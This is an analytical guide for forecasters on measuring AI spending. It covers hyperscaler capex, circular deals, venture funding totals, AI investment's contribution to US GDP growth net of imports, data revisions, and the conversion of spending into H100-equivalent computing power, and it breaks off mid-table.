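A forecaster who can't reproduce Goldman Sachs's adjustments should use capex for the world and BEA's series for the United States, and avoid moving from one to the other.

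### Estimating Amazon's AI spending

Amazon's latest quarterly accounts support only a wide estimate of its AI spending. An industry average doesn't fit Amazon because the company also builds warehouses. IEEE ComSoc estimated that about 75 percent of the five largest companies' 2026 capex was for AI, but applying that share to Amazon's $78.7 billion of capex gives $59 billion, which is more than AWS spent in total.

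A better method starts from AWS capex and asks how much of it could be for AI.

| Assumption | AI spending, July–September 2026 | Share of Amazon's capex |
|---|---|---|
| Only the increase since the same quarter of 2025 is for AI | $26 billion | 33% |
| AI makes up 75 percent of AWS capex | $38 billion | 49% |
| All AWS capex is for AI | $51 billion | 65% |

The lowest estimate assumes that AWS bought no AI hardware in the summer of 2025, which is certainly false, and that its ordinary spending has stayed flat since. The highest assumes that AWS spent nothing on ordinary cloud servers, although Amazon's management reports that customers who adopt AI also use more of its core services. A narrower range of 60 to 90 percent of AWS capex, or $31 billion to $46 billion, seems reasonable, but it is a judgment that no published figure supports.

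All of these estimates leave out any AI hardware that Amazon buys outside AWS and any capacity it rents under operating leases. They also can't be reliably scaled up to a full year, because AWS's share of Amazon's capex varies by quarter. It was about 79 percent in the second quarter and 65 percent in the third. A forecaster who needs an annual figure should repeat the calculation for each quarter and add up the results.

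For Amazon, the main uncertainty is how much of the cloud business is for AI. For Microsoft it would be leasing, and for Meta the projects in separate companies. Applying one percentage to all four hides these differences, although the total may still be reasonably accurate if some errors cancel out.

### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from the supplier. Such deals link chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers, so capex forecasts partly depend on the same investors who appear in the funding databases.

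In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, one of its main shareholders, according to a transcript of the *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Herrera reports that Anthropic, in which Microsoft also holds a stake, must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computers between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses them. That is about $7 billion a year. *Hyperscalers Plan $700B Data Center Spending Surge in 2026* (2026), a summary of industry news, lists a five-year, $300 billion computing contract between Oracle and OpenAI, and a deal in which Nvidia would trade $100 billion of chips for equity stakes.

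Microsoft's accounts give an idea of how much of its future business depends on a single customer, OpenAI. At the end of June 2026, customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of future business with the company, 84 percent more than a year earlier, which implies an earlier total of about $368 billion. Excluding OpenAI, the contracts grew by 25 percent, so other customers' contracts were worth at most about $461 billion. OpenAI therefore accounted for at least about $217 billion, or roughly a third of the total.

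Circular deals account for a minority of Microsoft's current cloud revenue but a much larger share of its order book. Customers other than the leading AI developers provided nearly 90 percent of its $214 billion of cloud revenue in fiscal 2026, so the developers paid a little more than $21 billion. Cloud companies plan their capex around orders as well as current revenue.

The errors in funding totals, capex and chip sales are linked, which matters for forecasts. If investors became less willing to fund unprofitable developers, the developers might fail to honor their contracts, and cloud companies would buy fewer chips. All three measures would fall together. They also rise together, so increases in all three are not independent evidence of a boom.

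Circular deals can also raise reported profits. Excluding the effect of its stake in OpenAI, Microsoft reported other income of $2.8 billion for April to June 2026, which it attributed to a gain on its investment in Anthropic. A gain like this can come from a higher valuation of the developer's shares, which gives the investor no cash to spend on servers.

### What funding databases count

Researchers calculate a funding total by selecting the AI companies in a commercial database such as PitchBook, Crunchbase or Preqin and adding up their deals. The totals for 2025 differ by almost a factor of three.

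| Source | AI funding in 2025 | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | About $211 billion | Venture funding |
| OECD, using Preqin data | $258.7 billion | Venture capital |
| Stanford AI Index | $581 billion | Venture capital, private equity, minority stakes, mergers and acquisitions |

The Stanford total is more than twice the OECD's mainly because it covers more kinds of deal, including acquisitions. Forecasters estimating what developers can spend should leave acquisitions out, because the purchase price goes to the previous owners.

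The gap of almost $50 billion between the AI totals from Crunchbase and the OECD seems to come from differences in which firms they classify as AI firms. Their totals for all venture capital are close. The OECD counted $427.1 billion, of which 61 percent went to AI firms. Crunchbase's AI total was about half of all the venture funding it recorded, which implies an overall total of about $420 billion.

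No natural boundary separates AI firms from other companies. A laboratory that trains language models is clearly an AI firm, and a company that sells accounting software with a chatbot might be. As more software companies add AI features and mention them to investors, more of them will meet a loose definition. Part of the rise in AI's share of venture capital, from 30 percent in 2022 to 61 percent in 2025, may therefore reflect companies describing themselves differently.

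The boundary is also unclear for companies that own computers. The largest category in the OECD's data is IT infrastructure and hosting, which received $109.3 billion in 2025, or 42 percent of the total. Firms in this category spend much of their money on servers, and that spending can appear again in a capex total. Of all the money these firms had raised since 2012, 43 percent came in 2025.

Funding totals also depend on whether they include debt. Suppose a company that rents out AI chips raises $2 billion from shareholders and borrows $8 billion against the chips. Venture capital totals would normally include only the $2 billion, while a broader measure of private financing might include all $10 billion. Without the debt, the company's recorded funding would be much smaller than its purchases. Totals can also mislead when a corporate investor pays partly in cloud services or chips. The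 database may record the full value in dollars, although the developer can spend the non-cash part only with the investor.

The date a database assigns to a deal can strongly affect its annual totals because a few deals make up most of the money. Deals of more than $100 million accounted for 73 percent of the OECD's total, and those of more than $1 billion for about half. Investors in such deals often pay in installments, sometimes only when the developer meets certain conditions. If a database recorded Nvidia's $100 billion chip deal in full when the companies announced it, the entry would equal 39 percent of the OECD's worldwide total for 2025. If it recorded the money as Nvidia paid it, the amount would be spread over several years, and some of it might never appear.

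A forecast of next year's spending needs the payment dates of funding rounds, since a developer can't spend the money before receiving it. Databases more often have the announcement date, because companies publicize their rounds but seldom the installments in which they are paid. For the largest developers, each deal is worth checking by hand.

### How later additions change past years

Funding totals for past years keep changing. Databases add deals that companies did not announce at the time, and small early rounds are especially likely to be added late. Databases also reclassify companies. If a software company that raised $200 million in 2021 becomes an AI company in 2026, a database that labels whole companies will add the $200 million to its AI total for 2021.

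Revisions to past figures can greatly distort growth estimates that combine editions of the same report. The 2024 edition of the Stanford AI Index put private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023. The 2025 edition reported $33.9 billion for 2024, an increase of 18.7 percent, which implies that the 2023 estimate had been revised up by 13 percent to $28.6 billion. Combining the 2023 figure from the 2024 edition with the 2024 figure from the 2025 edition would give growth of 35 percent, almost twice the rate that Stanford reported.

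Late additions also tend to make the latest growth rate in any single download too low, because databases have had less time to find the most recent year's deals. This effect is probably smaller in AI than in other sectors, because the largest deals dominate the total and are reported immediately. It may be larger for countries where typical rounds are small. As with official statistics, a forecaster should record the vintage and ideally keep a copy of the download.

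### Market research totals for "AI spending"

The largest published totals come from market research firms, which add up what customers pay for anything with AI in it. One of these firms, Gartner, forecast in September 2025 that worldwide AI spending would reach $1.48 trillion that year and about $2 trillion in 2026. The 2025 total was more than three times the $416 billion of hyperscaler capex in Vanguard's chart because of the kinds of spending it includes.

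| Component of Gartner's forecast | 2025 | How national accounts would treat most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones with generative AI | $298 billion | Household consumption |
| AI services, such as consulting | $283 billion | Running cost, or investment if the work creates lasting software |
| AI-optimized servers | $268 billion | Investment |
| AI processors | $209 billion | Intermediate consumption, inside other products |
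| AI application software | $172 billion | Running cost if customers subscribe |
| AI infrastructure software | $126 billion | Running cost if customers subscribe |
| PCs with AI features | $90 billion | Investment or household consumption, depending on the buyer |
| Rental of AI-optimized cloud computers | $18 billion | Running cost, unless the renter is doing research |
| Generative AI models | $14 billion | Running cost |

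Phones were the largest item, ahead of servers, which made up 18 percent of the total and are the only row that is clearly investment. The forecast also lists processors separately from the servers, phones and computers that contain them, so the total can include the price of a chip twice.

Growth in these totals is as hard to interpret as their level. Gartner expected spending on phones with generative AI to rise from $245 billion in 2024 to $393 billion in 2026. Most buyers would have replaced their phones anyway. As manufacturers put AI features into more models, spending moves into the AI category even if people buy the same number of phones at the same prices.

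Such forecasts suit a company estimating the size of its market. They are unsuitable for measuring investment or forecasting computing power, though the server row is of some use for the latter. Even that row needs checking against chip makers' reported sales, because the number of machines it counts depends on how Gartner defines an AI-optimized server.

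## Working out how much AI investment adds to economic growth

Economists' estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US economic growth in 2025 range from almost none of it to 92 percent, though most use the same BEA tables. The estimates differ mainly because only some subtract imported hardware. They also count different categories of investment as AI.

### Why an imported server leaves GDP unchanged

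GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians usually calculate it by adding up what people, companies and governments spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Consumption, investment and government spending all include goods made abroad, so statisticians subtract imports to leave only domestic production. When the cloud company in the earlier example buys its $100 server from Mexico, investment and imports each rise by $100, and US GDP stays the same.

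Imported AI equipment is counted as investment in GDP and then subtracted as imports, so it is misleading to call imports a drag on growth, as news reports often do. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grew a solid 2.2% in the second quarter*, an Associated Press report, calculates that imports took nearly 1.7 percentage points off growth in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of a surge in chips and other AI products. The arithmetic is correct, but the economy would not have grown 1.7 points faster without those imports, because the investment in imported servers would have disappeared from the accounts too.

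How much this matters depends on the import content of AI investment, which is the share spent on goods made abroad. That share is high for hardware. American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Asia make most of them, and much server assembly takes place in Asia and Mexico. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, US imports of computers and their parts equal more than half of US investment in information processing equipment, a category that covers computers, communications gear and similar machines.

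### A worked example

In a hypothetical economy with stable prices, GDP grows by 2 percent, from $1,000 billion to $1,020 billion. Companies import 80 percent of their servers and produce all their software and buildings domestically.

| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Software | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Data center buildings | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| **AI investment** | **20** | **32** | **+12** |
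| Imported servers | 8 | 16 | +8 |
| **AI investment minus imports** | **12** | **16** | **+4** |

To find the contribution to growth, an analyst divides the change in AI investment by the previous year's GDP. AI investment rose by $12 billion and the previous year's GDP was $1,000 billion, so AI investment contributed 1.2 percentage points before subtracting imports. After subtracting imported servers, it contributed 0.4 points.

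Suppose households also bought $4 billion more imported laptops in the second year. Trade statistics may not separate laptops from servers, so an analyst could easily subtract both.

| Method | Contribution | Share of the 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Count all AI investment and ignore imports | 1.2 points | 60% |
| Count all AI investment and subtract imported servers | 0.4 points | 20% |
| Count only servers and subtract imported servers | 0.2 points | 10% |
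| Count all AI investment and subtract all imported computers | 0 | 0% |

The 20 percent figure is correct for AI investment as a whole. The last method is wrong because it subtracts the laptops from AI investment, although spending on them is counted in household consumption.

Import content also limits the damage to growth if a boom ends. If AI investment in this economy stayed flat instead of rising by another $12 billion, the direct loss would be about 0.4 percentage points of growth rather than 1.2, because the related imports would stop growing too. Many warnings about the economy's dependence on AI use the larger number.

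### Where the 92 percent came from

The highest estimate comes from Harvard economist Jason Furman, who said, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025. These categories include office computers and payroll software, and the figure does not subtract imports.

People who repeat the number often leave out both qualifications. A feature published by the Richmond Fed, one of the regional Federal Reserve banks, attributes nearly 92 percent of GDP growth in that half-year to "AI investments" and describes them as a larger contributor to overall economic activity than consumer spending. That confuses the level of activity with its growth. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of the US economy, while the two categories Furman used are about 4 percent.

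Furman's figure is high even among estimates that ignore imports. The investment bank Evercore ISI put AI's share of growth in the same half-year at 70 percent before subtracting imports. J.P. Morgan put the contribution of AI-related capital spending at 1.1 percentage points. In the data available at the end of 2025, growth in the two quarters was −0.6 and 3.8 percent, an average of 1.6 percent, so 1.1 points would be 69 percent of growth. If growth had averaged 1.2 percent, the same 1.1 points would have been 92 percent. A small difference in measured growth can therefore change the share greatly when growth is weak.

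At the other extreme, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI investment added almost nothing to growth in 2025. It had already drawn attention to imports in its research that year. A result near zero is easiest to reach for hardware alone, because imports offset less of the investment in software, much of which American companies write themselves. A forecaster should check whether a near-zero estimate counts software and which imports it subtracts.

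### Three calculations compared

The St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) compares the AI boom with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It uses four categories, which Wells (2026) lists in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* as information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data center construction. According to a summary by Peerlabs (2026), these categories contributed 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 0.81 points for similar categories in 2000. The calculation does not subtract imports. Growth averaged 2.5 percent over those three quarters in 2025, so the four categories accounted for about 39 percent of it.

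The comparison with 2000 is more useful than the level because it applies much the same method to both periods. It would still mislead if imports made up a much larger share of hardware's value in 2025 than in 2000, because each dollar spent in the earlier boom would then have added more to domestic production.

In a Bank of Italy study, Carpinelli and colleagues used the same two categories as Furman but subtracted technology imports. This lowered the estimated contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They describe the average as around 20 percent of growth, but their quarterly figures work out to about 15 percent (1.1 points out of a total of 7.5). Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in those quarters, about four times as much as technology investment.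 Evercore's estimate for the first half of 2025 was similar once it subtracted imports, as was the estimate in Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026), which was 0.4 points for the whole of 2025.

Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board counted software, data centers, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment, but not research or communications equipment. For each category, they multiplied its share of GDP in the previous quarter by its real growth at an annual rate. If computer investment was 1 percent of GDP and grew 8 percent in real terms in a quarter, it would contribute 1 percent × 8 × 4, or 0.32 percentage points. A further term adjusts for compounding, but it is tiny at normal growth rates.

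They include trade in computers, peripherals and parts, but the trade data do not show which of these goods went to households. As a compromise, they multiply imports of these goods by the share of capital goods in total imports of capital and consumer goods. If the country imported $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, each dollar of imported computers would count as 60 cents.

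That share is an average across all kinds of goods, from machine tools to clothing. Businesses probably import a larger share of their computers during a server boom, so the method probably subtracts too little. It also doesn't subtract chips imported separately for assembly in American factories. Both choices raise the estimated contribution. Counting all power facilities also raises it, since many have nothing to do with AI, while leaving out research lowers it.

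According to the data behind the note's chart, AI-related investment contributed about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026. BEA's growth estimate for that quarter was then 2.1 percent, so the contribution was about 35 percent of growth.

| Estimate | Period | Investment counted | Treatment of imports | Contribution | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Ignored | Not given | 92% |
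| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | The same, plus research and data centers | Ignored | 0.97 points | 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Subtracted | 0.4 points | 15% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centers, power facilities | Partly subtracted | 0.73 points | 35% |

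The last two rows of the table use different categories and subtract imports differently, so they do not show that AI's contribution nearly doubled between 2025 and early 2026. All the estimates also count ordinary software and equipment, so even the ones that subtract imports overstate AI's contribution.

AI investment's contribution to growth is safer to quote in percentage points than as a share of growth. Carpinelli and colleagues put it at 0.3 points in the first quarter of 2025, when GDP was estimated to have shrunk by 0.6 percent, which gives a meaningless share of −50 percent. BEA has since revised growth in that quarter to 0.1 percent, which would make the share 300 percent.

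### What these calculations leave out

Adding up investment captures only the construction of AI infrastructure. Carpinelli and colleagues also summed the growth in value added of computer manufacturing, data processing and publishing, and computer systems design. These industries contributed about 0.5 points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or nearly 40 percent of growth over the half-year. This method needs no adjustment for imports, because value added counts only domestic production. But it is a poor measure of AI, because more than half of the second-quarter contribution came from computer systems design, which includes a great deal of ordinary IT work.

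The spending method can also miss American income from hardware assembled abroad. Suppose a cloud company imports a $100 server, and $40 of the price goes to the American company that designed the chips. The accounts subtract the full $100 as an import. The $40 should return to GDP as an export of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the statistics may not record all such income, which would make an estimate that subtracts imports too low.

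The accounting contribution of AI investment also differs from its effect on GDP. Without the AI boom, some of the electricians and capital would have gone to other projects, so GDP would have been lower by less than the contribution suggests. Rising share prices, on the other hand, add to GDP in a way the contribution leaves out. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, whom Wiseman quotes, argues that growth increasingly depends on wealthier households spending more because of gains in AI shares. That spending is counted as consumption, and none of the calculations in the table attribute it to AI.

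### The third quarter of 2026

BEA first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent on October 29, 2026, and raised its estimate to 4.3 percent on November 25. The table combines figures from BEA's two releases with figures from Wiseman (2026), *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, and a Chinese news report, 牛 (2026), *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*.

| Growth at an annual rate, third quarter of 2026 | First estimate | Second estimate |
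|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| GDP in current dollars | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Consumer spending | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Business investment, excluding housing | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Business investment in equipment | 20.9% | 21.8% |

Consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, so its revision of 0.4 points added roughly 0.3 points to GDP growth, a third of the total change. Investment accounted for much of the rest. The large change was in software, while equipment, which includes servers, hardly changed. Investment in intellectual property, which is mostly software and research, grew by 13.6 percent in the second estimate, and 牛 reports that software contributed 8.9 points of that. If software makes up about half of the category, it grew at an annual rate of about 18 percent, compared with 9.6 percent in the first estimate.

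IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports BEA's explanation that the software revision mainly reflected revised producer-price data. A lower price estimate raises real investment even if dollar spending stays the same, so companies did not necessarily spend more on software than BEA had first thought. BEA also raised GDP growth by 0.6 points in current dollars and 0.9 points in real terms, so about a third of the revision to real growth came from lower estimated prices.

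Some coverage nevertheless treated the revision as news about AI. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the revision to stronger consumer spending and business investment driven by software and the AI buildout. 牛's headline called AI investment the core engine of growth. A forecaster who raised an estimate of AI spending on this basis would mostly be responding to a change in software prices.

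Menzie Chinn found on Econbrowser that BEA's second GDP estimate revised up both investment in computers and software and imports of computers and semiconductors. The investment added about as much to GDP growth as the imports subtracted. BEA lowered its estimate of semiconductor imports but raised the total for computers and semiconductors combined.

Zero is probably too low for AI's net contribution, because some of the imported chips went into cars, phones and other products, and others may not have been used yet. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in investment mainly to inventories and equipment, with wholesalers and manufacturers adding the most to inventories. If a wholesaler imports a chip and stores it, the accounts subtract the import and add the chip to inventories, with no effect on GDP. Chinn's calculation includes the import but not the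 inventories, so it understates AI's contribution. When a server maker later uses the chip, the calculation overstates AI's contribution.

Chinn's figures for the contribution to growth are also quarterly rather than annual, so they need to be multiplied by about four before they can be compared with the 0.73 points that Soto and colleagues found.

### How much growth estimates change

BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP over about three months and later revises older quarters in its annual updates. The last four quarters show how much the estimates can change.

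| Quarter | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate | After the September 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% (part of the update) | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | Not yet published | Not applicable |

The second estimate of total growth differed from the first by an average of 0.5 points, up or down. In the three quarters that have had an annual update, the average difference from the first estimate was 0.8 points. Four quarters are too few for a reliable long-run average, but these revisions are about as large as AI investment's contribution to growth in the estimates that subtract imports, which was 0.4 points in 2025 and 0.73 in early 2026.

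Revisions can go up or down, so a forecaster cannot correct for them by adding a fixed amount. Reuters' *US fourth-quarter GDP growth revised lower to a 0.5% rate* (2026) linked the cut for late 2025 to lower estimates of business investment, including inventories. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) left second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent because a higher estimate of consumer spending offset a higher estimate of imports. The overall growth estimate can therefore stay the same even when the components that matter for AI are revised.

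Annual updates can change categories, source data and price indexes as well as growth rates. BEA's data center line appears only in tables published since the September 2025 update. The September 2026 update raised second-quarter growth by 0.7 points, mainly because of higher investment, consumer spending and government spending, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). The update added data from the delayed business survey, tax statistics and the National Science Foundation's research surveys. BEA (2026) also planned to replace a consumer price index for software and accessories with a composite that includes producer prices for games and hosting services. Both spending and prices can therefore differ from those in older tables.

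The update also weakened the basis of the best-known AI estimates, because Furman, the St. Louis Fed, the Bank of Italy and the Federal Reserve Board all used tables from before September 30, 2026. Growth in the first two quarters of 2025 now stands at 0.1 and 4.0 percent, an average of about 2 percent instead of 1.6. If the contribution of equipment and software had stayed the same, Furman's 92 percent would now be about 72 percent. That contribution probably changed too, so updating these estimates soundly requires repeating the whole calculation with the new tables.

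### Keeping to one vintage

Mixing figures from different releases distorts growth calculated from official statistics, just as mixing editions distorts growth in funding totals. A forecaster should therefore record the release date of every official figure and calculate growth only from figures in the same release.

A share of growth is also valid only if the contribution and the growth rate come from the same release of the data. Soto and colleagues calculated the Federal Reserve note's 0.73 points from the tables available in July, when BEA put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.1 percent. It is therefore not valid to divide the 0.73 points by BEA's second estimate of 1.6 percent, which gives a share of 46 percent, or by its updated estimate of 2.5 percent, which gives 29 percent.

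A forecasting question about economic growth should name the estimate that will settle it, because revisions can change the answer. The answer to "Will the US economy grow by more than 4 percent in the third quarter of 2026?" was no on October 29 and yes on November 25. A question about AI investment should also name the BEA categories to count and the imports to subtract, since those choices can change the figure by more than the revisions do.

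## Converting spending into computing power

Companies around the world spent about 63 percent more on AI chips in 2025 than in 2024, but the total computing power of the chips they bought more than tripled. Both figures come from adding up quarterly estimates in *Chip performance per dollar* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI. A forecaster who assumed that computing power purchases grew as fast as spending would have underestimated the computing power bought in 2025 by almost a factor of two.

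The usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H100 was the leading AI chip of 2023, and a chip with twice its peak speed counts as two H100-equivalents.

### From capex to chips in use

The table converts the capex of a hypothetical company that spends $100 billion in a year, at 2025 chip prices.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the AI part of capex | 75 percent | $75 billion |
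| Keep only the spending on chips | 45 percent of the AI part | $34 billion |
| Divide by the price per H100-equivalent | $12,500 | 2.7 million |
| Leave out chips that are not running yet | One quarter | 2.0 million |
| Subtract older chips that the company retires | 200,000 | 1.8 million |

Under the first two assumptions, about a third of capex goes to chips, which is roughly the share the hyperscalers spent on them in 2025. Epoch AI's figures add up to $196 billion of AI chip purchases worldwide that year. Epoch AI also reports that five hyperscalers held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their share of chip spending was similar, they bought $139 billion of chips, or 33 percent of the $416 billion of capex in Vanguard's chart.

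The $12,500 price is the 2025 average, down from about $24,000 in 2024. Individual companies can pay much more or less. Late in 2025, an H100-equivalent cost about $11,200 with Nvidia's GB300 and about $4,400 with Google's TPU v6e. It had cost more than $80,000 with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China under US export controls. Google's advantage is partly due to accounting, because Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay manufacturers, but Nvidia's at a sale price that includes Nvidia's profit. Even so, Google may get far more computing power per dollar of capex than a company that uses only Nvidia chips.

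A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The company pays for land and buildings before it buys most of the chips, so its spending on chips can be well below a third of capex at first and well above it later. Capex also leaves out capacity that the company leases, which needs a separate estimate.

One large site provides a rough check on the $28,000 or so that the hypothetical company pays for each H100-equivalent, including buildings and equipment. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon and Anthropic's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, had computing power equal to 700,000 H100s and a capital cost of $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with the price of the chips there. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites a cost of about $4,000 for Amazon's Trainium2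 chip and counts 1.5 of them as one H100-equivalent. The chips at New Carlisle would then have cost only about $4 billion, leaving $31 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's capital cost estimate may assume more expensive hardware than Amazon used.

### Estimating computing power from electricity

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate computing power from electricity use rather than capex. They allocate the projected electricity use of American AI data centers among types of chip, according to each type's share of the installed hardware. Dividing each type's electricity by the chip's rated power gives the hours those chips can run. They multiply these hours by the chip's speed to get computing power, and by its hourly rent to get dollars.

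Suppose a data center draws 140 megawatts all year and each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The data center can run 100,000 chips for 8,760 hours each, or 876 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that computing is worth about $1.75 billion a year, whether or not the owner rents any of it out.

| Year | Rental value of US AI computing | H100-equivalents | Rental value per H100-equivalent |
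|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | 1.1 million | $33,900 |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 3.4 million | $26,500 |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 10.7 million | $20,500 |

The last column, dollars divided by computing power, fell by 22 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025. If it keeps falling by 23 percent a year, a dollar will buy 1.3 times as much computing power after one year and 2.2 times as much after three. A forecaster who projected spending correctly but assumed constant prices would understate the growth of computing power over three years by a factor of about 2.2.

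These dollar figures are rents, so they should not be mixed with capital expenditure. The $219 billion is the value of using all American AI chips for a year, including those bought earlier, so it is not comparable to the $196 billion that the world spent on new chips in 2025. Likewise, $20,500 is the cost of using one H100-equivalent for a year, not of buying one.

Korinek and McKelvey hold the rent for each type of chip constant, using the lowest contract rate they found. The fall in price therefore comes entirely from newer chips making up a larger share of the total. If rents for existing chips rise, the method gives the right amount of computing power but too low a dollar value. An error in the electricity figures affects both. Those figures come from a projection published in 2024, so the 2025 estimate is partly a forecast.

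The adjustment for chip type is essential because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 the year after that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

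### Checking the estimate against chip sales

An alternative is to count the chips. Since most chip companies do not publish unit sales, You et al. start from revenue, divide it among products and then divide each product's revenue by an estimated price. They estimate that AMD's MI300X sells for $10,000 to $15,000, so $1 billion of revenue could represent 67,000 to 100,000 chips. For Amazon they work mainly from the size of known data centers, and for Huawei from other analysts' estimates.

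Korinek and McKelvey use Epoch AI's sales data to check their electricity-based estimate. They add up each quarter's deliveries and assume that owners use the chips at a constant rate. This gives spending growth of 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025, compared with 145 and 142 percent in the electricity-based estimate. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for geography, since the sales figures cover the whole world and the electricity figures cover only the United States.

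Geography cannot explain the whole gap between the two estimates. Over the two years, spending grew 10.4-fold in the world estimate and 5.9-fold in the American one. If both were right, the American share of world spending would have fallen by 43 percent, so even a share of 100 percent in 2023 would have dropped to 57 percent by 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. Recent sales make up most of that total, so the American share in 2025 was probably well above 57 percent.

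Missing data on older chips probably explains more. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other companies. A running total that leaves out older chips starts too low, which makes its growth rate too high. If the missing chips equalled half the recorded total for 2023 and stayed in use, including them would cut growth from 291 to 194 percent in 2024 and from 166 to 147 percent in 2025, close to the American figure for that year.

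The amounts of computing power follow the same pattern. If buyers installed chips immediately, chips sold from 2023 onward would have provided an average of 0.5 million H100-equivalents worldwide during 2023 and 13 million during 2025. Taking 72 percent of each gives 0.4 million and 9.3 million for the United States. Korinek and McKelvey's figures are three times as high in 2023 but only 15 percent higher in 2025, when chips sold before 2023 make up little of the total. The 2025 level is therefore a more reliable forecasting input than the growth rates leading up to it.

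Growth estimates also depend on the years chosen. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes an earlier Epoch AI estimate, puts growth in total capacity at 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Over three years, the older rate gives 36-fold growth and the newer one 16-fold. The newer rate may reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026, as Epoch AI notes.

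### Training models and serving users

Developers use chips for research, including training new models, and for inference, which means running finished models for users. Data on the split is scarce, so Korinek and McKelvey assume it is even. Epoch AI's interpretation of reported figures for OpenAI supports this assumption for 2025 but suggests that research took more than half in 2024. OpenAI is only one company, and cloud providers that mainly serve customers could have a very different split.

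The assumption affects forecasts of AI training, but not estimates of spending or physical computing power. If a developer's computing power grows 3.1-fold in a year while the share it uses for research falls from 70 to 50 percent, its research computing grows only 2.2-fold. Forecasting the largest training run takes another step, because Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to the final training of models.

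The split between training and inference also affects the estimate of AI output, because Korinek and McKelvey find that output from inference grew 39-fold in 2024 and output from training about 9-fold. An even split gives the published total of 2,290 percent growth. A 70 percent share for training in both years would give about 1,690 percent.

### How long chips last

When purchases are growing quickly, a chip's lifetime has little effect on total computing power. Scrapping every chip sold in 2023 would have removed only 6 percent of the computing power sold from 2023 to 2025.

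Chip lifetimes become important if growth slows. If the computing power sold each year kept growing 2.5-fold, chips more than four years old would make up about 3 percent of all the computing power ever sold. If it grew 20 percent a year, they would eventually make up 48 percent. A long-range forecast that assumes spending will plateau, as analysts' consensus does after 2027, therefore needs an explicit assumption about when companies retire chips.

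Accounting depreciation is a poor guide to when a company will retire a chip. A company that bought an H100 for $30,000 in 2023 and spread the cost evenly over five years would value it at $15,000 after two and a half years, but the chip would still do as much work as when it was new. Companies retire a working chip when its earnings no longer cover its running costs, or when they need its space and electricity for a better one.

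Rental prices suggest that many older chips are still worth running. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), the median advertised price for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The chips and sellers in each group change over time, so these medians do not track the rent of any single chip.

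### Choosing a price index

The price measures available to forecasters differ enormously, partly because they track different things.

| Measure | What it tracks | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
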